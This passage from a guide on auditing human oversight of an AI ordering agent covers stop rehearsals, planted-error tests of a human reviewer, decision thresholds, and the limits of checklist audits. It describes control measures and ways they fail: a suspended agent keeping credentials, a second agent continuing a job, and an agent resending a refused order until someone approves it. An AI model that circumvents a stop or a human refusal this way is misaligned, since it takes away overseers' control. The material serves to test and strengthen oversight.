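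The head of maintenance should repeat the rehearsal when the planner is on holiday, and once without warning the administrator. For some failures, such as OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal, how long it takes someone to notice matters more than everything that follows.

The rehearsal should also cover what happens after the agent stops. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a safe-stop design in which an independent monitor watches for forbidden actions, a gate blocks them before they take effect, a controller puts the system into a safe state, and a named person authorises the restart. The proposal is conceptual, with no working version or measured stopping times, but each part suggests a test. The administrator can check whether a suspended agent still has a valid password, whether a second agent carries on with a job it has already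 received, and whether a scheduled task switches everything back on.

### Step 5: decide in advance what follows

Before the tests, the head of maintenance writes down what action will follow each result. Her thresholds are judgment calls, and a chemical plant would set stricter ones.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds any limit without approval | The administrator removes the permission that day |
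| The planner catches fewer than 24 of 30 planted errors | The agent may only draft orders above 500 euros, and a buyer places them |
| She stops more than one good order in ten | The factory improves the information shown with each request |
| Reaching a safe state takes more than ten minutes | The agent runs only while someone who can stop it is on duty |

When the reviewer misses errors, the second rule in the table takes the action away from the agent, and a buyer places the large orders. The buyer has to look up the part and the price, and may catch mistakes that a person who only clicks "approve" would not. Requiring more approvals, for example by lowering the agent's limit from 500 to 200 euros, would send more requests to a reviewer who is already missing errors.

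Chance will sometimes trigger this rule unfairly. A planner who really catches 80 per cent of errors would fall short of 24 about four times in ten. The factory can accept that because the consequence falls on the agent and is easy to reverse. The test would be far too imprecise to justify dismissing the planner.

In its guidance, the ICO also asks organisations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior managers. It suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. Without a fallback, the factory would be under pressure to keep using the agent however badly the test went, because it would still need to order seals.

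A result holds only for the arrangement that the factory tested. If the model changes, the factory should repeat steps 2 to 5 and base the planted errors on what the new model gets wrong. If the agent gets a new task, the head of maintenance has to start again from the list. Repeating steps 3 and 4 is enough when a new planner starts or the existing planner gets more agents to supervise. Permanent planted errors make retesting easier because the factory already has a baseline.

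### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that can help an auditor find the cause of a poor score. The paper treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. A person can reliably prevent harm only if some available action would prevent it, she knows about the danger and the action, she is able to decide on the action and carry it out, and she wants to do so.

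| Condition | Question for the auditor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | When the planner refuses an order, does it stay refused? | Follow 20 refusals through to the supplier, and time a stop |
| Access to the relevant facts | Could a colleague recognise the error from what was on her screen? | Show the missed orders to someone else who knows the work |
| Self-control | Is she alert enough, and does she have enough time, to act on what she knows? | Compare her detection rates in the first and last hours of a shift |
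| Fitting intentions | Does she lose anything by refusing? | Read her targets, and ask what happened after her last five refusals |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that routinely ignores the supervisor's decisions. The planner may have a working "refuse" button, but if the agent sends the order again an hour later and a colleague approves it, her refusal achieved nothing. An auditor who only checked that the button existed would miss this.

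When the planner lacks the facts, the employer can check where the information got lost. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the information was available, whether the supervisor noticed it and whether she interpreted it correctly. If the request for ten pumps didn't show how many the factory needed, training the planner would not have helped. If she missed the number because it was in small grey type, the screen needs a new design. If she saw the number but thought pumps came in boxes of ten, she needs to learn how pumps are packaged.

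As Sterz and colleagues use the term, a person can lack self-control because of the job rather than their character. Their example is a job overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so dull that a normal person can't stay focused. The planner who loses concentration after 300 similar requests would be in the same position.

An auditor can examine supervisors' incentives but can't observe their intentions directly. EDPS describes how Polish employment offices used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override the software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees passed notices on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to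 file a report after each override may also let an output stand even when they doubt it. An auditor could compare the number of clicks needed to refuse an order with the number needed to approve one.

Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees what and tried it on a hiring case with two official overseers. Filling it in revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly between the two that neither would act.

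Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that one who also has fitting intentions is effective. On this account, a planner who had no time to read a request was not responsible for missing the error in it. They caution against treating their definition as a legal one. They also don't specify how fully each condition must be met, because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of control.

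### Checklists and empirical tests

An auditor could turn the four conditions into a checklist, and much AI auditing may work this way. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act might ask whether the supervisor has learned about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. The factory could truthfully answer yes to all three even if its planner misses most errors.

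In an empirical test, people supervise the system for a set time, and the employer measures whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct them. This provides direct evidence, but it costs more, requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to a different workplace. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about small companies with no compliance department. They point out that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible, which is another reason to write down the thresholds first.

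Other proposals for checking compliance with the AI Act tend to rely on checklists for human oversight. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's requirements into specific checks. Each is either a control, which examines processes and documents, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. All seven checks on human agency and oversight are controls, whereas those on technical robustness include several tests. One of these tests deliberately introduces faults to see whether the system recovers. Planted errors apply the same idea to the supervisor, and such a test could be added, since Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as open to extension.

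Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it might miss the most dangerous case, in which the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It seems better to use the checklist first to find faults that can be detected without an experiment. If the planner has no way to refuse an order, the factory should fix that before testing her for 15 weeks. Once the arrangement passes the checklist, the factory should test it, starting with the actions that could do the most harm.

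Such a test need not take more staff time than a small employer can spare. Preparing 14 false orders might take a colleague a day, and the stop rehearsal took 31 minutes. The test could show that the planner misses half of the errors, which is what the factory most needs to know. It would not meet the standards of a scientific study, and it couldn't show which of two screen designs works better.

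### Whether a regulator can check

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that outsiders can verify human oversight at all. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but Bauer argues that a regulator can see only that the company assigned and trained someone, which is "a poor proxy" for that ability. The ability is also invisible in the system's output, and it fades from lack of practice when the system works well.

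Bauer is right about records of training and appointments, but one study the paper cites weakens the larger claim. In it, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, and the researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. They could measure this because they knew the correct diagnoses. A seeded test works in the same way, so employers can observe whether supervisors are able to override an output by giving them an occasion to do so.

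A regulator would still have to trust the employer's test. The factory could plant obvious errors, warn the planner or leave a bad month out of the results. The regulator could make this harder by asking for the dated test plan, the planted errors and every answer. It could also supply its own errors without showing them to the employer beforehand. No regulator could do this at every workplace, but an employer that knew it might be chosen would have a reason to test honestly.

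Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, prefers a financial guarantee. A company that sells AI-assisted work would promise to pay if the work failed and the customer could prove it. A company whose staff catch errors could afford this promise, while one whose reviewers only sign things off would risk ruin. Customers could therefore judge a company's supervision from the guarantee in a way they can't from a training certificate. This works only if courts enforce payments large enough to deter companies with poor supervision from making the promise. Bauer's argument for larger payments depends on courts accepting that maintaining human skill is an interest worth protecting, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so.

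A company would need to know how many errors its reviewers miss before it could work out what it can safely promise.
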